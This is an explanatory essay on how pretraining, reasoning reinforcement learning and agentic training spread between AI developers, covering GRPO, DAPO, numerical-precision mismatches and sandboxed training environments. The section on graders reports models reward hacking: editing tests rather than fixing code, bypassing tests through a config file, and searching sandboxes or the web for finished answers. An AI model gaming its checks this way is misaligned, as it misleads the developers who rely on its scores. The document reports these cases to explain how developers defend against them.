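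Hugging Face published two long guides in 2025. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains how to spread training over many chips, and *The Smol Training Playbook* follows a 3-billion-parameter model from planning to release. The team training that model had to start over after about a trillion tokens because of a bug in its tensor parallelism. Meta had lost several runs to the same kind of code four years earlier. Other groups share whole projects. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and Marin, which began at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including the ones that fail.

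By August 2026, large-scale pretraining was the subject of a lecture, Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. It draws on real runs to give "do-this-not-that" advice about data preparation, parallelism, failures and automatic restarts. In 2021, BigScience had to learn some of this from the developers of the training software.

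### What the manuals leave out

Most published lessons about pretraining come from runs far smaller than those at the frontier. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, took roughly 9,000 times as much computing power to train as OPT-175B. BLOOM's engineers ran into new faults when they scaled to 48 servers, and teams that scale to tens of thousands of chips probably run into others that no public guide describes. The companies that have solved those problems have little reason to write about them.

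The guides also describe what worked more fully than they explain why it worked. Google's remedy for PaLM's loss jumps is easy to copy, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the same trick will work with a different design or a new kind of chip. Similarly, a team with different text can't simply reuse the proportions in a published data mixture. The leading companies mostly keep their mixtures secret.

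### Does it still matter who trains the model?

If pretraining skill has spread widely, a model's developer should matter little to its performance after accounting for the computing power used to train it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded reasoning models, such as o1, because they had no data on the computing power those models use while answering. Their results are therefore evidence about whether the skill barrier eroded within the pretraining paradigm, but they can't test whether a new paradigm renews it.

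They used a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. The result here was a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. With these numbers, ten times as much computing power would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent. The release period accounts for improvements shared across the field, and the developer term accounts for whatever makes one company's models consistently better for the computing power they use. The remainder is everything specific to a single model.

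Computing power explained about a third of the differences in scores, and the developer explained 14 to 18 percent. The developer's share reflects secret techniques, better data and distillation as well as tacit skill. By the developer estimates, Microsoft used computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. It would be odd to conclude that Microsoft's engineers were that much more skilled than DeepSeek's. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same company, even after allowing for release dates.

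Mertens and colleagues also compared the best model from the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, GPT-4.5, and found that the share of performance due to computing power rose from 77 to 88 percent. This is consistent with skill mattering less as a paradigm matures, but the comparison covers only two models, and GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much computing power as Llama 2 70B. When they repeated the analysis with a mathematics benchmark, the share fell from 75 to 73 percent. Their equation also treats each developer's advantage as fixed for the whole period, so it can't show whether the advantages were shrinking.

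Computing power and skill are hard to separate. Only a team that can keep a huge cluster working can put that much computing power into one model, but the regression counts the result as an effect of scale. It also includes only the computing power behind finished models, so the months that BigScience lost on its 104-billion-parameter model wouldn't appear in the data, though they are a clear example of a delay caused by a lack of skill.

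## Did reasoning RL create a new barrier, and how fast did it fall?

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and would place among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. OpenAI disclosed little more about its method than that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, so rivals had to work out the rest themselves.

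### Guessing at o1's method

Many outsiders suspected that OpenAI had trained o1 to search through possible lines of reasoning. A program can do this with tree search, which tries several next steps from each point and pursues the most promising, as game-playing programs do. It can also use a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument, not just the final answer.

*O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a progress report on one team's work up to October 8, centers on both ideas. The team planned to build trees of reasoning steps, score the steps with a process reward model, and turn the trees into long written thoughts for training a model. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) laid out a "roadmap" for reproducing o1 in which search generated the model's training data. The replication team had meanwhile found a shortcut, and its second report, *O1 Replication Journey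 -- Part 2* (2024), describes surpassing o1-preview through simple distillation.

By the end of the year, larger companies had their own reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. QwQ solved 50 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, compared with the 74.4 percent OpenAI reported for o1 in September.

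The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. According to its accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, level with a December version of o1. It was still behind on some tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where it scored 71.5 percent, below the 77.3 percent that o1 had reached in September.

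The 4.3-month gap is hard to interpret as a measure of skill. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it already had relevant work to build on. OpenAI had also been working on o1 for some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than 4.3 months.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with its own pretrained 671-billion-parameter model. In an experiment named R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compared the answer with the correct one or ran the model's code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the right format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, its answers grew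 longer, and it began to check and revise its own work.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers with one another. Older methods usually train a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO avoids that expense by having the model answer each question several times and giving each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

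If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then changes the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the answers:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

The ratio is the answer's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so there is no extra benefit to making a good answer much more likely in one update. The drift term measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself. Engineers choose ε and β, but the original paper gave no value for ε.

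R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used a longer process for R1. It first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other everyday tasks, then trained the base model again on the whole collection. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests.

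Only that final round used a learned judge, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. DeepSeek had kept such judges out of R1-Zero's training because a model can learn to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover R1, explains that the judge became usable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

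The paper also describes DeepSeek's failed attempts at the two approaches outsiders had been guessing at, process reward models and tree search. Process reward models ran into trouble because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit the scorer. Tree search failed because text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to judge half-finished answers. DeepSeek cautioned that these failures didn't prove the approaches unworkable, but they gave any team that had spent the autumn building reasoning trees a good reason to stop.

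### What the paper left out

Publishing R1's method did not make it easy to repeat. On March 17, eight weeks after R1's release, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong described their attempt in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model on which DeepSeek had also tested its method. DeepSeek's version scored 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, while their run with plain GRPO scored only 30 percent.

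They found that other groups had struggled too, and suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details. They then made five changes that together raised the score to 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

| Change, in the order the team added it | Problem it addressed | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | The grader penalized sound reasoning just for running out of room | 36 |
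| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Unlikely tokens could hardly become more likely, so answers grew too similar | 38 |
| Increase the penalty gradually as an answer nears the limit | The model had no warning before the cutoff | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, rather than every answer | Tokens in long answers counted too little, whether they were good reasoning or gibberish | 42 |
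| Replace questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | These give every answer an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them | 50 |

The clipping change shows that a single setting can have a large effect on training. With ε at 0.2, the usual default, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise to at most 1.2 percent in an update, while a token at 90 percent can rise almost to certainty. Over many updates, the common choices crowd out the rare ones and the model stops exploring, which is the entropy collapse Verma encountered at step 30.

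The total gain of 20 points is large, but the small steps in the table are less certain. The team averaged the scores over 32 attempts, but the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The value of each change may also depend on which others the team had already made.

Each of these fixes can be described in a sentence, so if DeepSeek knew them and left them out, they were algorithmic secrets. But it may have avoided the problems another way. A later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* fills one gap. The drift term in the formula discourages the model from moving away from a reference version. The expanded paper explains that DeepSeek regularly replaced this reference with the latest version of the model, which let the model change much more over thousands of steps. Keeping the original reference would have held the model back. Yu and colleagues had independently reached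 a similar conclusion and removed the drift term.

The same expanded paper describes another misleading default. PPO, the older algorithm, did much worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when it used the default setting from most open-source versions, but nearly as well once DeepSeek adjusted that setting. BigScience had also lost time to a bad default.

Other parts of the work are harder to put into a recipe. Yu and colleagues write that small changes in data or settings can produce large differences in the result, and that even well-founded predictions often turned out wrong. They therefore watched answer length, reward, entropy and token probabilities for signs of trouble, but none of these was a sufficient guide. Answer length could stall or fall for long stretches of a run, and the final reward on the training problems often correlated poorly with accuracy on new ones. Learning to tell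 when a change in these measures signals a problem takes practice, much like choosing which saved copy of OPT-175B to restart from.

### A rounding error that stopped a model from learning

Some problems appeared only when teams moved to larger models. In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax reported in *MiniMax-M1* that the reward did not rise early in the training of its 456-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model eventually scored 86 percent on the 2024 AIME, above R1's original score.

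The cause was a mismatch between two programs. Generating answers is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning, so engineers use one program designed to generate text quickly and another to update the parameters. Both run the same model and should give each token the same probability, but they round numbers differently. The updating program then uses the wrong probabilities for the generated answers and changes the parameters by the wrong amounts. Small errors can build up over a long answer. If the probabilities differed by 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 22,000.

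MiniMax compared the probabilities from the two programs and found a correlation of only about 0.9. Its engineers checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer. When they switched that layer to FP32, a more precise 32-bit number format, the correlation rose to about 0.99 and the reward began to climb. They hadn't seen the problem in smaller models with a more conventional design, so small test runs might not have revealed it.

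On August 5, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the mismatch also affected widely used open-source training software. They proposed correcting for it by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by

min(updating program's probability ÷ generating program's probability, C)

where the cap C stops a few tokens from dominating.

In October, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blamed the mismatch on BF16, the number format that had made BLOOM's pretraining run smoothly. After 1, the next number BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16. BF16's wide range was worth this coarser rounding in pretraining, but by the time reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has already settled the size of the values, so precision matters more. Qi and colleagues found that going back to FP16 made training more stable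 and improved results across several algorithms and models. The change took a few lines of code, because standard training software still included the technique that keeps very small values from rounding to zero in FP16.

Specialists disagreed on the remedy. Qi and colleagues cited evidence that MiniMax's change to the output layer didn't always prevent a collapse, and estimated that corrections like Yao's added about 25 percent to the cost of training. They noted that another team had succeeded by aligning the two programs by hand, which took deep expertise and a lot of engineering.

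*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), a study by researchers from Meta and several universities, provides the most careful measurement of MiniMax's fix. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and estimated the highest score each recipe would approach with unlimited computing power. Using FP32 in the output layer raised that estimate from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 means solving every problem on every attempt. Three runs of their final recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, well below the 0.09 gain.

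But when they removed the fix from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, apparently because other parts of the recipe also protected it from numerical errors. The fix helped again when they moved to Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model. An engineer who tested it only on the small model with a good recipe could reasonably have dropped it, and then gotten worse results on a larger model.

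Software developers soon made the mismatch easier to handle. The documentation of verl, the open-source library that the DAPO team had used, now describes a built-in correction that users can switch on. Swift, another training toolkit, can measure the mismatch and report it during a run. MiniMax's engineers had needed a layer-by-layer investigation to find the fault. By April 2026, ten months later, it was the subject of a guest lecture at the University of Virginia, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026).

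### From craft to prediction

A developer who knows the individual fixes still can't tell whether a recipe that works in a small run will work in a large one. Pretraining had scaling laws to help with this early on. OpenAI published its first in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for language models had nothing comparable when o1-preview appeared. In October 2025, 13 months later, Khatri and colleagues still described scaling it as "more art than science."

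They tried to change this by fitting a curve to the early part of a run and using it to predict the rest:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000.

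The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, which few universities could afford. It found that many of the choices researchers had been debating, such as how to weight tokens or normalize rewards, mainly affected how fast a model learned. The loss function (the formula that training optimizes) and the numerical precision more strongly affected how good the model could become. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a team that compares methods only by early scores may pick the wrong one.

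The final recipe, ScaleRL, combined existing methods, including an algorithm from MiniMax and a variant of the DAPO team's rule for skipping uninformative questions. It outperformed the DeepSeek, DAPO and MiniMax recipes in the researchers' tests, but they worked mostly on mathematics and left long tasks with tools for future work. By late 2025, a capable team could read how to run reasoning RL stably at moderate scale. The leaders had used far more computing power by then, and nobody had published a comparable guide to training at that scale.

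### Why Meta took longer

Meta is the best case for a barrier that lasted well beyond R1. It had plenty of chips and had trained several generations of successful models. But *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, "draw yawns from developers." In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* reports that Meta also went on a hiring spree, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

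Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, almost 15 months after R1. It scored 42.8 percent on a difficult health benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 40.1, and narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of agentic web research. Unlike the Llama models, it is closed. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) describes a reasoning mode in which several copies of the model work in parallel.

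A shortage of tacit skill would explain much of this. By the summer of 2025 Meta could read R1's method and the DAPO team's fixes, but it evidently thought it needed people as well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the new laboratory spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems "from the ground up." Meta's position seems similar to that of the laser laboratories, which also needed contact with experienced builders.

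There are other explanations, however. Meta may have gained more from its new employees' secrets than from their skill. It also spent heavily on equipment, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, puts the cost of staffing and equipping the laboratory in the billions. Meta's stake in Scale AI suggests it may have wanted better data too. Management could have been the main problem, in which case the reorganization may have both helped and cost time. Fortune (2026) reports that employees felt "whiplashed" as Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rebuilt the team.

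The cause of Llama 4's problems is also disputed. Critics alleged that Meta had trained it on benchmark answers, which would have inflated its scores. A Meta AI executive at the time called the claim "simply not true." Either way, the episode is weak evidence about reasoning RL, because the first Llama 4 models were not o1-style reasoning models and Meta released them less than three months after R1's paper.

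Some evidence suggests that Meta didn't lack general knowledge of reinforcement learning. Several ScaleRL researchers did their work at Meta and published it six months before Muse Spark came out. One of their starting models was Llama 4 Scout, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A large company can have experts without having a team that can build a frontier model, but their work makes it harder to blame Meta's delay on lacking a skill that only OpenAI and a few others had.

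MiniMax, a smaller company, completed its full reinforcement learning run in three weeks on 512 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700, and published the results five months after R1. If reasoning RL had required expertise that only people from the leading laboratories had, MiniMax should have struggled more than Meta. Meta's case is therefore better evidence that a rich company can fail to organize the skill it needs than that the skill was still rare in 2026.

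### How much pretraining skill carried over

A reasoning model's quality came mostly from the model it started with. DeepSeek's method brought its own 671-billion-parameter base model to 71 percent on the AIME, but it brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 47 percent. Before MiniMax began reinforcement learning, it pretrained its existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70 percent of them science, mathematics, code and reasoning. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of the computing power used for pretraining. A laboratory that had already pretrained a good model had therefore done most of the computing needed for a reasoning model.

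Most of the additional skills that reasoning RL required were new to pretraining teams. In pretraining, the text is fixed before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material, so a fault in the grader or the generation software changes what the model learns from next. Pretraining habits sometimes made things worse, as using the BF16 number format did. But pretraining experience also helped engineers diagnose these faults, because they already knew how to trace a numerical error through a model and restart a failing run.

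In the earlier formula, *s*, the share of skill that carried over, was probably high for established laboratories. DeepSeek's quick success doesn't prove this, since a small *h*, the company's delay in the new skill, would also produce a low barrier. That delay may have been small because DeepSeek had been practicing reinforcement learning on mathematics since at least early 2024. The DAPO team's experience suggests that the new skill was a real obstacle, but only briefly. The team had a published method and a good base model, yet plain GRPO got them less than two-thirds of DeepSeek's score. They still passed that score within eight weeks of R1's release.

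At the threefold yearly progress Aschenbrenner assumed, a lead of 4.3 months amounts to a factor of only about 1.5, far below the 10- to 100-fold advantage he forecast. DeepSeek also did not make up for missing knowledge with an enormous training run. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have cost around $200,000 at the rental price implied by MiniMax's figures, not counting the base model or failed experiments.

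The price then rose at the frontier. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Followers that had learned the method now needed many more chips to keep up.

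## What is hard to copy in agentic training?

Reasoning RL needed questions with answers that a program could check. Agentic training also needs a computer for the model to work on, a task to do there, and a way to check whether the model did it. Developers have to build many of these environments, and much of the disagreement about the tacit barrier in this paradigm is about who can build good ones.

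*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes agentic training as a loop. The model attempts many tasks at once, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can run commands without affecting anything else. After each round of grading and updating, the updated model makes the next attempts. A single DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes, and one cluster of about 160 servers runs around 3 million a day.

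### One software repair, from prompt to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents on real bug reports. Suppose a calendar program crashes when a user leaves the date blank. The training program starts a sandbox from an image, which is a saved copy of the unrepaired project and all the software it needs. The model gets the bug report as its prompt. It finds the file that handles dates, reproduces the crash, edits a few lines and tries again, seeing the result of each command before choosing the next. When the model stops, the training program extracts a patch, which is the list of changes to the code.

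The training program applies the patch in a second, clean sandbox, so that nothing else the model did can affect the grade. It then restores the project's official tests and runs them. The attempt earns a reward if the patch fits and the tests pass, and scores zero otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, compares this score with those from the model's other attempts at the same task to update the parameters. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks.

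Small faults can corrupt the rewards. When Yan and colleagues graded the known solutions to 500 tasks under different conditions, 15 got inconsistent verdicts, including 11 that changed when the sandbox had no internet access. In two tasks, a patch that changed nothing passed the tests, so a model could have earned a reward without solving the task. An earlier version of the software could also report a failed command as a success, and the team can't tell from its records how often this happened.

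Amazon's team now checks before training that each task's known solution passes the tests and that an empty patch fails them. The check takes a few minutes of sandbox time per task and can be explained in one sentence, but a team that has never run such training may not think of it until a run has gone wrong.

### Learning little from long attempts

A repair may take hundreds of commands, but the grade shows only whether the whole attempt worked. Basic GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, including steps that wasted time. Useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so the model learns to prefer them, but only after many attempts.

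In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little a model learns from each attempt at a task in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token gives the model at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of the run. A pass-or-fail task gives it at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. Ord estimated that early reasoning models used more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and guessed that a task that takes a person about an hour and a half would use a million. On those long tasks, the model gets roughly a millionth as much information per token as in pretraining.

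These figures are upper limits, and Ord lists reasons they may matter less than they seem. Graders can give partial credit, and learning whether a repair worked may be more useful than learning the exact wording of a web comment.

Long attempts also increase the compute needed for experiments. Suppose a team wants to know whether a change to its training has raised the model's success rate from 50 to 55 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about 1,600 attempts with each version of the model. That takes 32 million tokens in total if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, but 3.2 billion if each is a million tokens long. Training the two versions takes additional compute.

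An engineer who can guess which of ten changes is worth testing therefore saves much more compute on long tasks than on short ones. This judgment is a tacit skill, but Ord's argument doesn't show that only the leaders' engineers have it. As in pretraining, extra chips can also partly make up for lacking it.

Researchers have published ways to assign credit more precisely. The older algorithm PPO can estimate progress during an attempt, and a newer method called GiGPO derives more detailed feedback from the final results. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), small models trained with either method solved more tasks than the same models before this training, even when both versions had many tries, and plain GRPO also worked.

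The leading laboratories may have better methods. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a SemiAnalysis report, Patel and AJ write that the version of PPO these laboratories use differs materially from the public one. That would be an algorithmic secret, though perhaps not a decisive one. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its technical report on a model launched in September, DeepSeek writes that it used no new algorithms in post-training and credits essentially all the gains from that stage to better tasks and environments.

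Followers have also found a way to give a model more feedback per attempt. The Chinese company Moonshot AI first trained nine specialist versions of its Kimi K3 model, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of effort. It then trained a final model to agree with them. The final model makes its own attempts, and the relevant specialist scores every token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of Moonshot's report. DeepSeek used more than 40 such specialists. But the specialists still have to learn from scarce rewards.

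### Keeping the chips busy

Some attempts take far longer than others, so expensive chips sit idle if the training program waits for the slowest. DeepSeek therefore keeps many attempts running and updates the model as soon as enough have finished.

Its engineers tried three ways of starting new attempts. When they sent out a full batch after each update, the training measurements swung wildly. When they waited for every attempt at one task to finish before starting another, the slowest attempts delayed everything else. They settled on counting finished attempts across all tasks and starting a new task whenever enough had come in.

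As a side effect, short attempts dominate the early training because they finish first, so DeepSeek can discard some of them. Long attempts may also span several versions of the model, so DeepSeek ignores tokens from versions that are too old. A follower can read about the two failed designs and skip them, but it still has to find its own cutoff for old tokens because DeepSeek doesn't give the one it used.

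Open software now does much of the remaining work. The framework in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trained agents for programming, research and general tool use, and ran 2.8 times as fast after its developers separated the stages of an attempt. *MOLT* (2026) presents a framework that handles models from 4 billion to 753 billion parameters, with training code short enough for one researcher to read in full.

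Sandboxes also spend most of their time idle, waiting while the model generates its next command. Waiting made up 74 to 91 percent of a sandbox's lifetime in Amazon's samples and can make up about 98 percent in Kimi K3's. Moonshot's system, AgentENV, can save and suspend a sandbox in 0.13 seconds and wake it in 0.05, and a suspended sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes to train and test K3.

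Moonshot and its partner kvcache-ai released AgentENV under a permissive license in July 2026 (Open Source For You, *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Rivals can now download a system that would have taken considerable skill to build, but they still need servers and people who can keep them running.

### Graders that the model learns to exploit

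Reward hacking is also a problem in agentic training. Patel and AJ cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code. One of Amazon's agents used a test configuration file to bypass the tests, and the training program now leaves such files out of the patch. DeepSeek's agents searched their sandboxes for leftover answers and looked online for finished versions of the software they were supposed to write. DeepSeek restricted the files and websites each sandbox could reach, but Huang and colleagues don't think any single mechanism can prevent all such behavior.

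Each fix is easy to pass on once found. In tasks about speeding up code for chips, for example, Moonshot penalizes several known tricks, such as storing earlier inputs. But a stronger model may find new tricks, and Patel and AJ write that engineers often discover a flaw only after the model has. A list of known exploits therefore goes out of date, so developers still benefit from being able to work out how a model got a suspiciously good score.

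Preventing models from cheating is probably the part of agentic training that depends most on tacit skill. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced cheating in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring, which they say took immense expertise. But the leaders aren't the only ones with this expertise, since Amazon, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all caught their models cheating and built defenses.

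### Tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

A model learns little from tasks it nearly always passes or nearly always fails. If *p* is its chance of passing, the most information one result can give is

bits = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, but about 0.29 bits when it passes 5 percent of the time and 0.08 at 1 percent. With eight attempts and a 1 percent chance of passing each, all of them fail 92 percent of the time, and GRPO then has nothing to learn from.

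The right difficulty for training questions depends on the model and rises as it improves, so a follower can't just reuse another company's selection. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training Qwen3, but Patel and AJ point out that finding questions at the edge of the model's ability took a lot of filtering and computing power.

DeepSeek has automated much of this work. One AI agent designs a task from a public software project or from someone's past session with a coding agent. Another builds the sandbox and the tests, and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors, unfair tests and loopholes. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and adjusts the difficulty. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding it for tasks that are both difficult and correct.

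DeepSeek's engineers have thus turned some of their judgment into software. The report describes each agent's role but not the agents' detailed instructions, which probably contain much of what the engineers learned.

### Memory and the software around the model

Long attempts use a lot of chip memory because an ordinary transformer stores data about every earlier token for later use. Most of Kimi K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead. According to codepointer, the remaining layers store 27,648 bytes per token, or about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all the layers did this, the total would be about 107 gigabytes. DeepSeek reduced the main part of V4.1-Flash's storage to 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens.

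Both companies published their designs. Moonshot also released fast code for running K3's new attention layers, but not its code for the backward pass, the step in training that calculates how to change the parameters. That code is an algorithmic secret. A capable rival could write its own, but this would take time.

An agent's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and manages its earlier results. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 percent of the problems with a simple public scaffold, 69.8 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code, and 65.5 percent with OpenCode, an open scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0 percent, so the choice of scaffold made more difference than the choice between these two models.

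Followers can easily get scaffolds. Moonshot and DeepSeek each trained their models with several, including Claude Code. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and the training program that lets MiniMax train with almost any scaffold. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai thanks 17 applications for their support, including the coding tools Cline, OpenCode and Roo Code.

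### Can a follower buy environments?

Patel and AJ make a good case that environment design is tacit knowledge that doesn't pass easily between companies. An environment has to respond quickly, run for hours without crashing, resemble the real job and resist exploitation. They note that people have described setting rewards for broad tasks as a "dark art," and they argue that reinforcement learning takes much larger engineering teams than pretraining.

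But AI laboratories can now buy environments from start-ups, so they don't need to know how to make them. Patronus AI, which supplies simulations for training agents, announced $50 million in new funding in June 2026, according to the references in *GlobeBench* (2026). Another start-up, Prime Intellect, runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish or download environments. A supplier with several customers spreads skill much as the Draper Company did with its loom.

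A laboratory that buys training environments still has to pick tasks that suit its own model and watch for exploits that the seller never saw. It also gains little advantage from an environment that its rivals can buy too. The leading laboratories keep most of their own environments private, so outsiders can't tell how much better these environments are than the ones on sale.

Followers also make environments themselves. Moonshot described a large-scale pipeline for generating agentic training data in *Kimi K2* (2025), and a year later it used 1.5 million different sandbox images for K3. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) explains that Moonshot generates tasks by combining items from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Moonshot's graders check the sandbox's final state, such as whether a database record has changed, and ignore the model's own account of its actions.

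### Data from users and experts

Scores from DeepSeek's report show where followers still fall short. The first two tests cover command-line work and software engineering. The last two are harder, and DeepSeek says Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires expert knowledge of science.

| Test (percent solved) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
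| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 51.8 |

Followers do about as well as Opus 5 on the first of the four tests and much worse on the last. If they lacked the general skill of agentic training, they should do badly on all four. Other results fit this uneven pattern. Moonshot acknowledges in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and codepointer notes that the gap is wide on research-level reasoning. The largest *K2-Horizon* model beat GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use but was far behind the closed models on a physics research test.

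One explanation is that followers lack expert data. A company can't easily write or grade a hard chemistry task without a chemist. Patel and AJ report that laboratories recruit people with doctorates to write questions and grading guides, and that Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake do a lot of business finding these people. Hiring them is expensive, but any company with enough money can do it. Model size could also matter, and DeepSeek contrasts V4.1-Flash with "giant models." But K3 is about five times as large as V4.1-Flash and did much worse on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so size can't be the whole explanation.

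Data from ordinary users is harder to buy. Patel and AJ consider records of product use the most important data of all, because these records show which jobs people want done and where the model fails. DeepSeek collects them from employees and outside partners who volunteer them, then turns the failures into training environments. A company with more customers sees more failures, and a rival couldn't remove that advantage by hiring the company's engineers.

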